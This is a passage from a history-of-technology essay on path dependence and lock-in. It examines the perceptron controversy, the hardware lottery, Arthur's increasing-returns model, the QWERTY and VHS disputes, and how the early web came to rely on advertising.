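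Power affects which alternatives were realistic. If a design won because one company could block its rivals, a different owner or a new law might have changed the outcome. Such changes would have mattered much less if the design won because nearly every group came to prefer it.

### The perceptron

Rosenblatt's neural networks are a rare case of a technology that lost, disappeared from the official story and then came back. Their main rival was symbolic AI, in which programmers write rules for manipulating symbols. Rosenblatt's best-known machine, the Mark 1 perceptron, had a grid of 400 light sensors wired to 512 association units, which fed 8 output units. Training changed only the links to the output units, so engineers call it a single-layer network.

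In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on symbolic AI at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what single-layer networks cannot do. They later said they wrote it partly because they saw money and effort going into misleading attempts to apply such networks.

The simplest example is a unit that should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit adds up the strengths of its active links and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Each link must be strong enough to exceed the threshold alone, since either input by itself should make the unit fire. The threshold cannot be negative, or the unit would fire with both inputs off. But then the two links together also exceed the threshold, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

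An extra unit in the middle solves the problem. Suppose both links have a strength of 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the middle unit subtracts 2 from the total only when both inputs are on. The total is then 0 with no inputs on, 1 with one and 0 with both.

Minsky and Papert also proved that, to tell whether the number of active points on its grid was odd or even, a perceptron would need at least one association unit linked to every point. This defeats the purpose of combining many small local observations. A conventional computer could do the task easily.

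These proofs covered networks with one trainable layer. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to more layers was "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Rosenblatt's side already knew the limits of a single layer and regarded single-layer networks as a first step. In a 1970 review, Rosenblatt's colleague David Block pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. Bernard Widrow, who had built neural networks at Stanford, thought Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it couldn't do anything.

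Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that all neural networks were a dead end. Olazaran argues that this happened because hardly anyone was left to dispute it. Widrow's group had moved to signal processing, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to robotics after its funding ran out in 1966. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, was funding symbolic AI. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leaders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their approach. Researchers such as Teuvo Kohonen and Stephen Grossberg were still working on neural networks, but far from the main centres of AI.

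Olazaran goes further and denies that one side's technical superiority can explain how a controversy ends, because what counts as superior is settled in the controversy itself. His own evidence suggests the less radical conclusion that funders had reasonable grounds for doubt, even though Minsky and Papert had not refuted neural networks. Nobody at the time had a good method for training networks with several layers, and two of the three main groups had given up before their book came out. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, doubted that more money would have helped, because the necessary hardware did not exist.

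### How the story changed

Trevor Pinch, who co-wrote the bicycle study, had distinguished two ways scientists discuss a disputed result. As Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020) explains, people who work on the problem treat the result as open to interpretation, while people outside treat it as settled and use it to tell the history of the field. For more than a decade, most AI researchers knew *Perceptrons* only as settled history.

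Minsky encouraged that reading at first. In 1981 he told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a successful way to train networks with several layers. Their method, back-propagation, works backwards from errors in the output to adjust the earlier links. The next year, about 1,500 people attended the first big neural network conference. By 1988 Papert was writing that AI had "appropriated" the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, and that more than half of it reported surprising things perceptrons could do.

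Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, concludes that the earlier reading of the controversy resulted from symbolic AI becoming an established and legitimate approach, and that people rewrote the history once neural networks revived. The rewritten history was not necessarily more accurate. In *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), Papert mocks the new version as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, in which he and Minsky are the huntsmen sent to kill the good one.

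Symbolic AI, too, is now at risk of being left out of the history of AI. The novelist Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for artificial intelligence. But that name would not fit the approaches that dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s, which owed nothing to statistics, according to a history column in Communications of the ACM.

### The hardware lottery

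Sara Hooker later made a more general version of Yovits's point about hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s but did not widely accept deep networks, which have many layers, until decades later. Training these networks consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Ordinary processors did this badly because they handled instructions one at a time and had to pass data through a narrow channel to and from memory. Graphics chips, developed for images and video games, could do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats.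 A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker thinks software also helped keep symbolic AI popular. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write.

She expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised, since a new one typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the same worry to language models. Chips optimised for transformers, the dominant design, could create a form of lock-in by leading researchers to neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in repeated steps.

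Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but some evidence would count against her argument. If engineers wrote fast code or built chips for capsule networks, and the networks still recognised images no better than their rivals for the same cost, then hardware was not what held them back. Her argument would also be weaker if chipmakers mostly followed ideas that had already proved themselves, because good hardware would then be a result of an idea's success. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design. Chipmakers did follow proven ideas when they designed today's AI chips, but they designed the graphics chips of the 2000s for games.

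Symbolic AI poses a problem for a strong version of Hooker's argument, because it lost its lead despite having the favoured languages and even specialised machines. Neural networks had also lacked more than hardware. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) credits their revival to huge amounts of data as well as computing power. Hooker's argument is most convincing as a claim about delay: unsuitable hardware can make a good idea look bad for decades.

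### Whether a lost rival could have won

A good history can establish that a technology had real rivals with competent backers, and why those rivals lost. To establish that a rival would have won under other circumstances, we would also need to know how it would have performed with more money, time and users, and defeated technologies rarely leave evidence of that.

Neural networks are an exception, because they eventually got all of these. Their success shows that Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgement was wrong, but not that Rosenblatt would have succeeded in the 1970s with better funding. Paul Werbos developed an algorithm similar to back-propagation in that decade and met resistance to the idea of using it for neural networks. In a more welcoming field, researchers might have had a training method about ten years earlier, but they would still have had to run it on the computers of the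 time. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that useful networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon 20 years earlier. If so, a different decision in 1969 could have changed the theory much more than the practical results.

The high-wheeler is a weaker candidate. Its riders had good reasons to like it, and in 1880 nobody could be sure which design would replace it, if any. But several makers were already working on lower bicycles, and far more people wanted to ride safely than were willing to risk serious injury. It is hard to think of a realistic change after 1885 that would have kept the high-wheeler dominant.

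## How small early leads become lasting dominance

Some competing technologies start out much more evenly matched than the high-wheeler and the safety bicycle were, and a small early lead can decide which one wins. This can happen when a technology has increasing returns, meaning it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Clancy thinks that only a few new technologies get an early lead, often for reasons that could easily have been different, and that those leads then grow.

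In 1890, the British economist Alfred Marshall wrote that if several competing firms all become more efficient as they grow, the market will go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but he could not say which firm that would be. In the 1980s, Brian Arthur, an economist at Stanford, got further by treating the growth of a market as a series of choices whose order depends partly on chance. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected his paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

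### Where increasing returns come from

Textbook markets usually have diminishing returns. A country builds its first hydroelectric dams at the best sites, so power from each later dam costs more, and other sources of energy keep a share of the market. Increasing returns tend to widen an early lead instead, and they have several causes.

A product has network effects when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. A fax machine is useless to someone who owns the only one. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The more connecting lines use a gauge, the more useful it is to a railway.

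Learning has a similar effect, because makers improve a technology as people use it. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an early version of his paper, mentions that supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once they had spent time in the air. Large producers also benefit from scale. A steelmaker can spread the cost of a plant over more tons, much as an AI company can spread the cost of training a model over more users. Complementary products add to the advantage. When many people owned computers that ran DOS, an early operating system for PCs, programmers wrote more software for it, which made DOS more useful.

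Switching costs, by contrast, make a technology expensive to leave without making it better, because people would have to retrain or replace their equipment. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* points out that a new technology then has to be better by enough to repay the cost of switching. If it is only slightly better, people will sensibly keep the old one, even though they would have been better off starting with the new one. Lock-in is the state in which switching costs are so high that an adopted technology persists even against better rivals.

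### Arthur's model

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one by one, as their old equipment wears out, and can't wait or change their minds later. Each person picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, given how many people have already adopted each. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

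Suppose half the people naturally prefer technology A and half prefer technology B, they arrive in random order, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| To an A fan | 10 + number of earlier A adopters | 8 + number of earlier B adopters |
| To a B fan | 8 + number of earlier A adopters | 10 + number of earlier B adopters |

The first person follows their own taste. But if A has four users and B has one, a B fan gets 12 from A (8 for the technology itself plus 1 for each user) and 11 from B (10 plus 1), and so chooses A. A lead of two exactly cancels the difference in taste, and we can assume people then still pick their favourite. Once either technology leads by three, everyone chooses it, so its lead can only grow.

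Until that happens, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each choice, like a running count of heads minus tails. At any point, A's chance of winning is the average of its chances after the next person picks A and after the next person picks B. Its chance therefore rises in six equal steps of one sixth, from 0 when B leads by three to 1 when A leads by three.

| A's lead | A's chance of winning | Average number of further adopters before the contest is settled |
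|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

If the first person to arrive prefers A, A's chance of winning rises from a half to two thirds. The contest takes nine adopters on average, but a quarter of the time it ends after three. Stronger increasing returns end it sooner. If each earlier adopter added 3 to a technology's value instead of 1, the first person's preference would decide the outcome for everyone.

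Arthur imagines an observer who knows everyone's preferences but not the order in which people will arrive, and he defines "small events" as whatever this observer does not know. The result therefore does not require real chance. Somebody with perfect knowledge could predict the winner, but a different order of arrival could still have produced a different winner.

Without increasing returns, the order in which people adopt hardly matters. If earlier adopters added nothing to a technology's value, A fans would always choose A and B fans would always choose B, whichever was ahead. After 10,000 people had chosen, one technology would typically lead by about 100 adopters, or 1% of the total. Increasing returns can also stop growing before one technology dominates. If earlier adopters could never add more than 1 in total, they could not outweigh a difference in taste of 2, and both technologies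 would survive.

Merit still affects the outcome in the model, if we measure it by the share of people who naturally prefer a technology. If 60% of people are A fans, A wins about 77% of the time. B wins the rest of the time, even though most people naturally prefer A. If 90% are A fans, B wins only once in 730 contests. A's victory would then be close to inevitable by the definition used for other outcomes, with or without increasing returns.

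A simpler process, the Pólya urn, shows how early chance can have lasting effects without producing a single winner. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The first draw makes two thirds of the balls one colour, while the hundredth changes the proportions by less than one percentage point. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Both colours always remain in the urn, whereas the losing technology effectively disappears in Arthur's model. Some markets may be more like the urn, with early luck fixing the shares of several surviving competitors.

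### Eight versions of the same music market

Nobody can rerun the market for a real technology, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several copies of a small market side by side in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by bands that hardly anyone knew. In two successive experiments, 14,341 people, most of them young Americans, could listen to the songs, rate them and download them for free.

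In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,400 people to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. People in these worlds also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. The songs appeared in a grid in random order in the first experiment, and in a list with the most downloaded song at the top in the second.

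People paid attention to the counts. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that participants in the first experiment had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song, compared with 7% for a song of average popularity. With the ranked list, these chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

This made success more unequal. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when a single song has them all. In the second experiment, it was 0.19 for the group without download counts and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds. In the first experiment, where the signal was weaker, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds.

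With download counts visible, a song's success also depended more on which world it was in. Its share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. These differences were about 50% larger with the ranked list than with the grid, although the increase narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In the second experiment, "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six worlds and in the top half in the other two.

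Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity in the group without counts as a measure of its quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Quality was much easier to see in the average of all eight worlds, and the songs' average ranks were very similar in the first and second experiments (correlation 0.93). Historians of technology can't calculate such an average because they have only one world to study.

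In a third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, success seemed to vary less between worlds than it had in the second. They listened to twice as many songs on average, and Salganik and Watts suspect that this made the better songs less likely to go unnoticed. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later study with 12,207 participants, researchers showed some of them a false ranking that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

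Music Lab is good evidence that imitation alone can make success depend on early events. It did not test the other sources of increasing returns, since a song sounds the same however many people download it, and nobody has to retrain to listen to another. The participants were also not very committed, as the median participant listened to one song and downloaded none, according to Salganik and colleagues' supplement to the paper. Early events could matter more in markets with strong network effects and switching costs, and less where one product is plainly better and buyers bother to compare.

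### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, who received the main typewriter patent in 1868, tried several key arrangements, partly to stop the mechanism from jamming. Remington began producing Sholes's machine commercially in late 1873.

The economic historian Paul David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the QWERTY keyboard survived because of when people adopted it, not because it was efficient. AcaWiki's *Clio and the economics of QWERTY* lists three features that he thought were responsible. The first was technical interrelatedness, which means that a typist's skill is useful only with the matching machine. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because employers had the machines. The second was economies of scale, since training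 and hiring became easier as more people learned one layout. The third was that the investment was nearly irreversible, because retraining typists on another layout was expensive.

In 1936 August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a keyboard that he said was faster, less tiring and easier to learn. The US Navy tested it during the Second World War and reported that retraining a typist would pay for itself within ten days. David repeated this figure and concluded that competition "drove the industry prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

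The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy report at an organisation called Dvorak International, and they described its flaws in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In the Navy's experiment, fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while eighteen who had extra training on QWERTY gained only 28%. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The report also did not explain how the Navy had chosen the typists. Another researcher, Earle Strong, said that Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, had run the experiment himself.

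In the 1950s, Strong carried out a more careful study for the US government. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to reach their old QWERTY speed on a Dvorak keyboard. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong advised the government to spend its money on more QWERTY training.

Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the popular account of QWERTY's early success, which claims that it triumphed at a typing contest in Cincinnati in July 1888 because the winner happened to use a Remington and was the only person who had memorised the keys. They found newspaper reports of many other contests. Months after the Cincinnati contest, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. QWERTY faced real competition for years from rival machines with capable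 typists.

Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism of the Navy report is convincing and leaves little reason to think that Dvorak's keyboard was dramatically better. Their evidence that QWERTY was at least as good is weaker. Strong's typists already knew QWERTY, so his study tested whether they should switch, not which keyboard a beginner should learn. They also point out that few people have changed their keyboard's layout, even though computers have made this almost free, "not counting retraining". But retraining was always the main obstacle. People would behave the same way whether Dvorak's layout was no better or was slightly better but not worth relearning.

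In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) argues that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ, were each highly efficient solutions to the needs and technical problems of their own settings. If so, QWERTY's early success was less of an accident than David supposed. Kay's argument does not explain why people still use QWERTY on phones and laptops, which have no type bars to jam, but David's account of typists and employers helps explain it.

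David could therefore have kept much of his argument without claiming that QWERTY was the wrong system. If several layouts were about equally good, the keyboard is a reasonable illustration of Arthur's model, in which two equally attractive technologies compete and one has to win, but not of an expensive market mistake.

### When lock-in is a mistake

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis complain that economists use evidence of harmless path dependence to support claims about harmful kinds. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence.

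| Degree | What happens | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects, but the result is no worse than the alternatives | Clock hands that turn clockwise |
| Second | The result turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when it mattered | Small British railway wagons, which suited early traffic but not later traffic |
| Third | The result is worse, and people could have avoided or corrected it at a reasonable cost | QWERTY, as David described it |

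The clockwise movement of clock hands is a harmless convention that arose arbitrarily from history. Arthur mentions a 1433 clock in Florence's cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise, and says that such clocks disappeared after about 1550.

Liebowitz and Margolis think avoidable mistakes are rare, because anyone who notices one can make money by correcting it. They discuss another of Arthur's examples, in which technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B only 4, but B improves faster with use. If each adoption of A adds 1 to its value for the next adopter, and each adoption of B adds 3, the first person chooses A, which makes A more valuable, and everyone else follows. Ten adopters then get a total of 145 from A (10 + 11 + … + 19), when they could have had 175 from B (4 + 7 + … + 31).

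Suppose a company owns B and understands its potential. It could pay the first adopter slightly more than 6 to choose B, and the second slightly more than 3. For the third adopter, B would be worth as much as A, so a token payment would be enough, and later adopters would choose B without being paid. The company would spend about 9 to create 30 in extra value, and it could recover its money by charging later users.

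This is a strong objection to treating Arthur's result as a law of markets, but it applies only when someone owns the better technology, knows how good it will become, and has the money to wait. Arthur deliberately left owners out of his model, and some technologies have none. A public standard or open protocol may have no sponsor who can subsidise its first users, while a company with a rival platform can easily afford to. Subsidies from an owner can also create a problem, because a company that pays to make its technology dominant will usually want to control it afterwards.

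The two economists' favourite counterexample is the contest between home video formats. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS arrived in 1977 with a larger cassette that could record for up to four hours, compared with two for Betamax. VHS took the lead within months and by mid-1979 was outselling Betamax by more than two to one. In four comparisons, a consumer magazine found the VHS picture better twice, the Betamax picture better once and no difference once, although Betamax is often said to have had the better picture.

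An early lead produces lock-in only when its advantages outweigh the rival's merits. Network effects did not protect Sony's lead in 1977, because buyers cared more about recording whole films than about using the more common format. Once VHS was ahead, network effects probably helped it win, since people wanted to swap tapes and rent films. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

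### How winning makes a technology better

In Arthur's model everybody chooses sensibly, so there are always good reasons to choose the winner. Suppose A has won and now has 100 users, while B has one. A new user who naturally prefers B would get a payoff of 108 from A and 11 from B. If surveyed, users would say that A was far better, even those who would have preferred B at the start, and they would be right. But B wins in half of all possible histories, and in those histories users would say the same about B.

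Adoption produced most of A's present superiority, so that superiority is no evidence that A's victory was inevitable. A's superiority does, however, make the outcome very hard to reverse. When A leads by three, a payment of slightly more than 1 is enough to make the next B fan choose B, which cuts A's lead to two and reopens the contest. When A leads by 100, the same B fan would want more than 98 to choose B, and an A fan more than 102. Arthur concludes that a government that wants to influence such a contest should act early, because a subsidy that could have changed the result at the beginning may have no effect later.

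His example is the car engine. Steam and petrol cars competed in the 1890s, and in North America petrol seems to have gained a decisive advantage between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol, and engineers spent decades improving petrol engines. In 1970 a NASA study estimated that a steam car engine could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel, perhaps less. Steam might have done well if it had received the same attention, although an engineering estimate is much weaker evidence than millions of working cars.

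Liebowitz and Margolis object that nobody can refute claims of this kind. For example, they argue that we can't know whether electric cars would have been better than petrol cars if manufacturers had developed them since 1900, because we can't know what engineers would have learned from research they never did. This is a fair objection, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that electric cars would still have been worse. When Liebowitz and Margolis wrote, in the 1990s, electric cars were clearly inferior. Manufacturers have since spent heavily on batteries, at first largely for portable electronics, and electric cars now compete with petrol ones. This does not prove that they could have competed in 1920, when much of the necessary chemistry was unknown, but it does show that their inferiority in the 1990s partly reflected where a century of engineering effort had gone.

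## How the early web came to be free and paid for by advertising

Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to help physicists share information. In the early 1990s, many more people used Gopher, a rival system that a small team at the University of Minnesota released in 1991. Gopher lost its early lead to the web after about three years. By then, companies were looking for ways to make money from web pages. A decade later, most pages were free to read and many carried advertising.

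### How the web overtook Gopher

A Gopher user saw a numbered menu, and each item opened a text, a search or another menu. Christopher Lee, in *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?*, points out that this was already a form of hypertext, in which readers follow links from one document to another. The people running each Gopher server kept its links in menus, whereas web authors put links inside their own documents.

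In March 1992 both teams presented their systems in San Diego to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. According to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016), Berners-Lee spoke in the evening, when many of the 530 attendees had left for dinner or the bar, and those who stayed did not find the web particularly promising. Berners-Lee then asked the Gopher developers whether they wanted to combine the two systems. Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, looked more closely at the web and turned him down. As McCahill remembers it, the web had no pictures and ran only on NeXT computers, which few people owned.

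One of McCahill's programmers, Bob Alberti, had suggested turning Gopher into a business, but the head of the computer centre refused. In early 1993, with its budget shrinking, the university asked businesses to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars to use its Gopher software. Users worried that the university might also charge for versions other people had written, according to Wikipedia's *Gopher (protocol)*. That March the Gopher team wrote an open letter complaining of "hysteria, misinformation, and rumor". Alberti now says the fee "socially killed Gopher".

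CERN, by contrast, put the web's basic software in the public domain on 30 April 1993. CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces the decision to the laboratory's founding convention, which required it to make its results generally available, and suggests that CERN would do the same again today. An institution can easily believe this about itself in hindsight. The purpose CERN gave in its 1993 memo was more modest: to encourage compatibility and common standards.

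Meanwhile, Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina at the University of Illinois had released Mosaic, a browser that showed pictures within the text and had a back button. It could also open Gopher menus.

According to figures Lee collected, the web's share of internet backbone traffic rose from 0.002% in January 1993 to 0.25% in June. Gopher's traffic grew elevenfold that year and was still ahead of the web's in September, so the fee did not drive users away at once. There were 6,958 known Gopher servers in April 1994, whereas CERN puts the number of web servers in late 1993 at just over 500. The web pulled clearly ahead around the middle of 1994. Lee warns that the traffic figures slightly overstate the web's use, because a single web page usually consists of several files.

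The fee, CERN's release and Mosaic came within a few months of one another, so we cannot tell from the traffic figures which mattered most. Berners-Lee wrote in 1996 that people had long preferred Gopher, until rumours about licensing made them reconsider. His agreement with Alberti about the fee is more persuasive because they were on opposite sides. Mosaic helps explain why Gopher lost despite its large lead. People who switched to Mosaic could still read all of Gopher's documents and could read the web's too, so Gopher's increasing returns also benefited the web.

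Lee argues that the outcome was not inevitable, and asks what Gopher would have become if everyone who worked on the web had worked on Gopher instead. Gopher programs soon gained many of Mosaic's features. A Gopher without a fee, or the hybrid that McCahill turned down, could plausibly have won. Readers would probably still have free software that displayed pictures and followed links, since people in both camps were working towards that. But server administrators might now maintain the links instead of authors.

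### Xanadu and the subscription services

According to Yesterweb's *This Wasn't Inevitable*, Ted Nelson had been planning a more ambitious system called Xanadu since 1960. He wanted links to work in both directions, so that readers could see which other documents quoted the one they were reading. He also wanted authors to receive a small royalty when people read or quoted their work, so paid reading was part of a hypertext design long before the web existed.

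The web's links go only one way. An author can link to any page without asking its owner, but the link breaks if the owner moves the page. Berners-Lee had good reason to accept this, because two-way links require the owners of both pages, or a central register, to keep their records in agreement. His original proposal, quoted in O'Reilly's *Decentralize now?*, called for linking existing systems "without requiring any central control or coordination". The proposal also treated copyright enforcement as secondary at CERN.

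The web's designers had also thought about backward links. W3C's specification *HTTP Request fields* (1992) describes a field in which the browser reports the page a reader came from, so that the server can list "back-links". This gave site owners some of what Nelson wanted without requiring anything of anyone else. Nelson still had no finished system to offer the public when the web appeared, so Xanadu's defeat is weak evidence about whether people would have liked it.

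Closed online services such as America Online (AOL), Prodigy and CompuServe were working businesses, which showed that people would pay to be online. Each company decided what its customers could see. Andreessen, who left Illinois and co-founded the browser company Netscape in 1994, wanted an internet that did not depend on these services, according to EBSCO's *Release of Netscape Navigator 1.0*. One advantage of the web was that anyone could add to it without making a deal with one of these companies. AOL itself soon offered its members space for websites.

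### Plans for a web that could charge

Berners-Lee and his colleagues also left a place for payment in HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages. The early specification includes a line called ChargeTo, where the browser would name an account and preferably the most its user was willing to pay, though the format was still "to be specified".

Raggett (1994), in *http hooks for payment for services?*, described to a mailing list how a server could charge for a page. The server would reply with the code 402, "Payment Required", and list the forms of payment it accepted. The browser would then repeat the request with a suitable ChargeTo line. Raggett added that the scheme still needed a way to authorise payments. His message shows that the code dates from 1994 or earlier, although recent accounts often date it to 1997, when a new version of HTTP reserved it for future use.

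Berners-Lee told Carvalho (2015) that he had "scribbled down" the code because he wanted the web to carry both paid and unpaid content. He was recalling this two decades later, but his account fits Raggett's message.

In a June 1995 interview in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, Andreessen likewise said that people could start charging for information once spontaneous payments of one, two or three cents became possible. A month later, Netscape announced Secure Courier, a protocol for credit cards, debit cards and "micro-transactions", with the support of MasterCard and the software company Intuit. A mailing-list post, *Secure Courier and Amex Card* (1995), preserves the announcement.

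People usually blame the failure of such plans on the cost of card payments. Visa says in a 2026 article on payments by software that fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic, and that the web ended up running on advertising instead. If a card payment costs the seller 25 cents plus 2% of the price, the fee is 65 cents on a $20 book and about 25 cents on a two-cent article, more than twelve times what the reader paid.

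Readers could have kept fees low by paying in advance, however. On a $10 deposit, the fee would be 45 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 500 two-cent articles it could buy. The harder problem was getting enough readers and sites to use the same kind of account, because neither group had a reason to adopt one that few in the other group used. Several companies tried to solve this problem and failed, including DigiCash, which developed a form of electronic cash and went bankrupt in 1998.

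Advertisers did not have this problem because they could pay for many views at once. At $5 per thousand views, each view costs half a cent, but an advertiser can buy a million with a single $5,000 payment. The online arm of *Wired* magazine began selling banner advertisements in 1994. In 2003 Google introduced AdSense, which let even tiny sites carry advertisements without looking for advertisers. By contrast, O'Reilly notes that taking payments from readers was an extra step that required a major commitment.

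### Two memories of an original sin

Two people who helped build the commercial web have since called its business model an "original sin", but they mean different things by it.

Ethan Zuckerman worked in the 1990s at Tripod, a company that hosted people's home pages for free. He wrote the code for the first pop-up advertisement, which opened in its own window. Slashdot's *The Man Responsible For Pop-Up Ads On Building a Better Web* quotes his explanation that advertisers did not want readers to associate their brands with whatever a user had put on a page. He apologised for the pop-up in a 2014 interview on the American radio network NPR (WUWM, 2014). He regretted the web's dependence on advertising more, and blamed it for training people to accept that companies would build profiles of them.

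Zuckerman says that advertising was the business model that got Tripod funded, so investors seem to have influenced the choice at least as much as programmers did. The History of the Web reports that Tripod's founders set out in 1992 to build an alternative to AOL or CompuServe for college students, and the idea of pop-ups came later. Zuckerman's claim that the web's builders chose advertising as the default overstates how deliberate the decision was. In 1995, large companies were still announcing new ways for people to pay online.

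Andreessen thinks the web's original sin was the failure to build payments into it. In 2019 he said that Netscape had tried very hard to put payments into the browser, but "it was not possible", because Visa and MasterCard could shut out anyone they did not want. Stratechery's *The Agentic Web and Original Sin* quotes these remarks at length.

Documents from the time confirm that Netscape tried, but they show card companies competing to take part. American Banker's *MasterCard Forms Link to Ensure Security of Transactions on Internet* reported that MasterCard was working with Netscape and Visa with Microsoft, and that MasterCard hoped to offer secure payments to all its merchants and cardholders as early as the middle of the year. According to a listener's notes on a January 1995 talk, forwarded in Hettinga's *Netscape & future developments* (1995), Andreessen expected secure transactions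 to be common by the end of the year and thought banks would make it much easier for small businesses to accept cards. That October, the five companies named in the title of Hettinga's *Mastercard, IBM, Netscape, CyberCash and GTE publish SEPP* (1995) published a joint payment protocol.

Visa or MasterCard may have been less helpful in private negotiations than they appeared in press announcements. But these projects were mostly about sending card details safely, and people did start buying things online with cards. The payment of a cent or two that Andreessen had hoped for never became a normal part of browsing.

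Andreessen's account has also changed. Birch quotes him telling an earlier conference, "We should have built payments in the browser", which suggests that he once thought Netscape could have done so. *From the Internet's Past to the Future of Crypto* (Andreessen and Haun, 2019) shows that he gave the 2019 version at a summit on cryptocurrency regulation organised by his own investment firm. The firm invests in cryptocurrencies, which offer a way to pay without the card companies, so this version of the story suited the occasion. Others have added errors. Economy of Bits' *Marc Andreessen's Original Sin* pairs Netscape with Visa and Microsoft with MasterCard, the reverse of what American Banker reported.

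### Whether readers would have paid

Stratechery argues that advertising would have won even if the card companies had cooperated fully. People dislike deciding, page after page, whether an article is worth a few cents, especially when they can read something else for free. The cryptographer Nick Szabo made a similar objection to micropayments in the 1990s, so this argument is not just a product of hindsight. Stratechery adds that writers have to do the work before they know whether anyone will pay. Card payments have become far easier since then, but most readers still do not buy single articles.

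The low cost of copying also favored free sites, since showing an article to one more reader costs almost nothing. If two sites carry similar news and one charges two cents, the other can attract its readers by charging nothing and selling advertisements. So many people could publish that someone was nearly always willing to do this. The argument is weaker for work that readers cannot easily find elsewhere. Stratechery itself is funded by subscriptions, which require readers to decide to pay once instead of hundreds of times.

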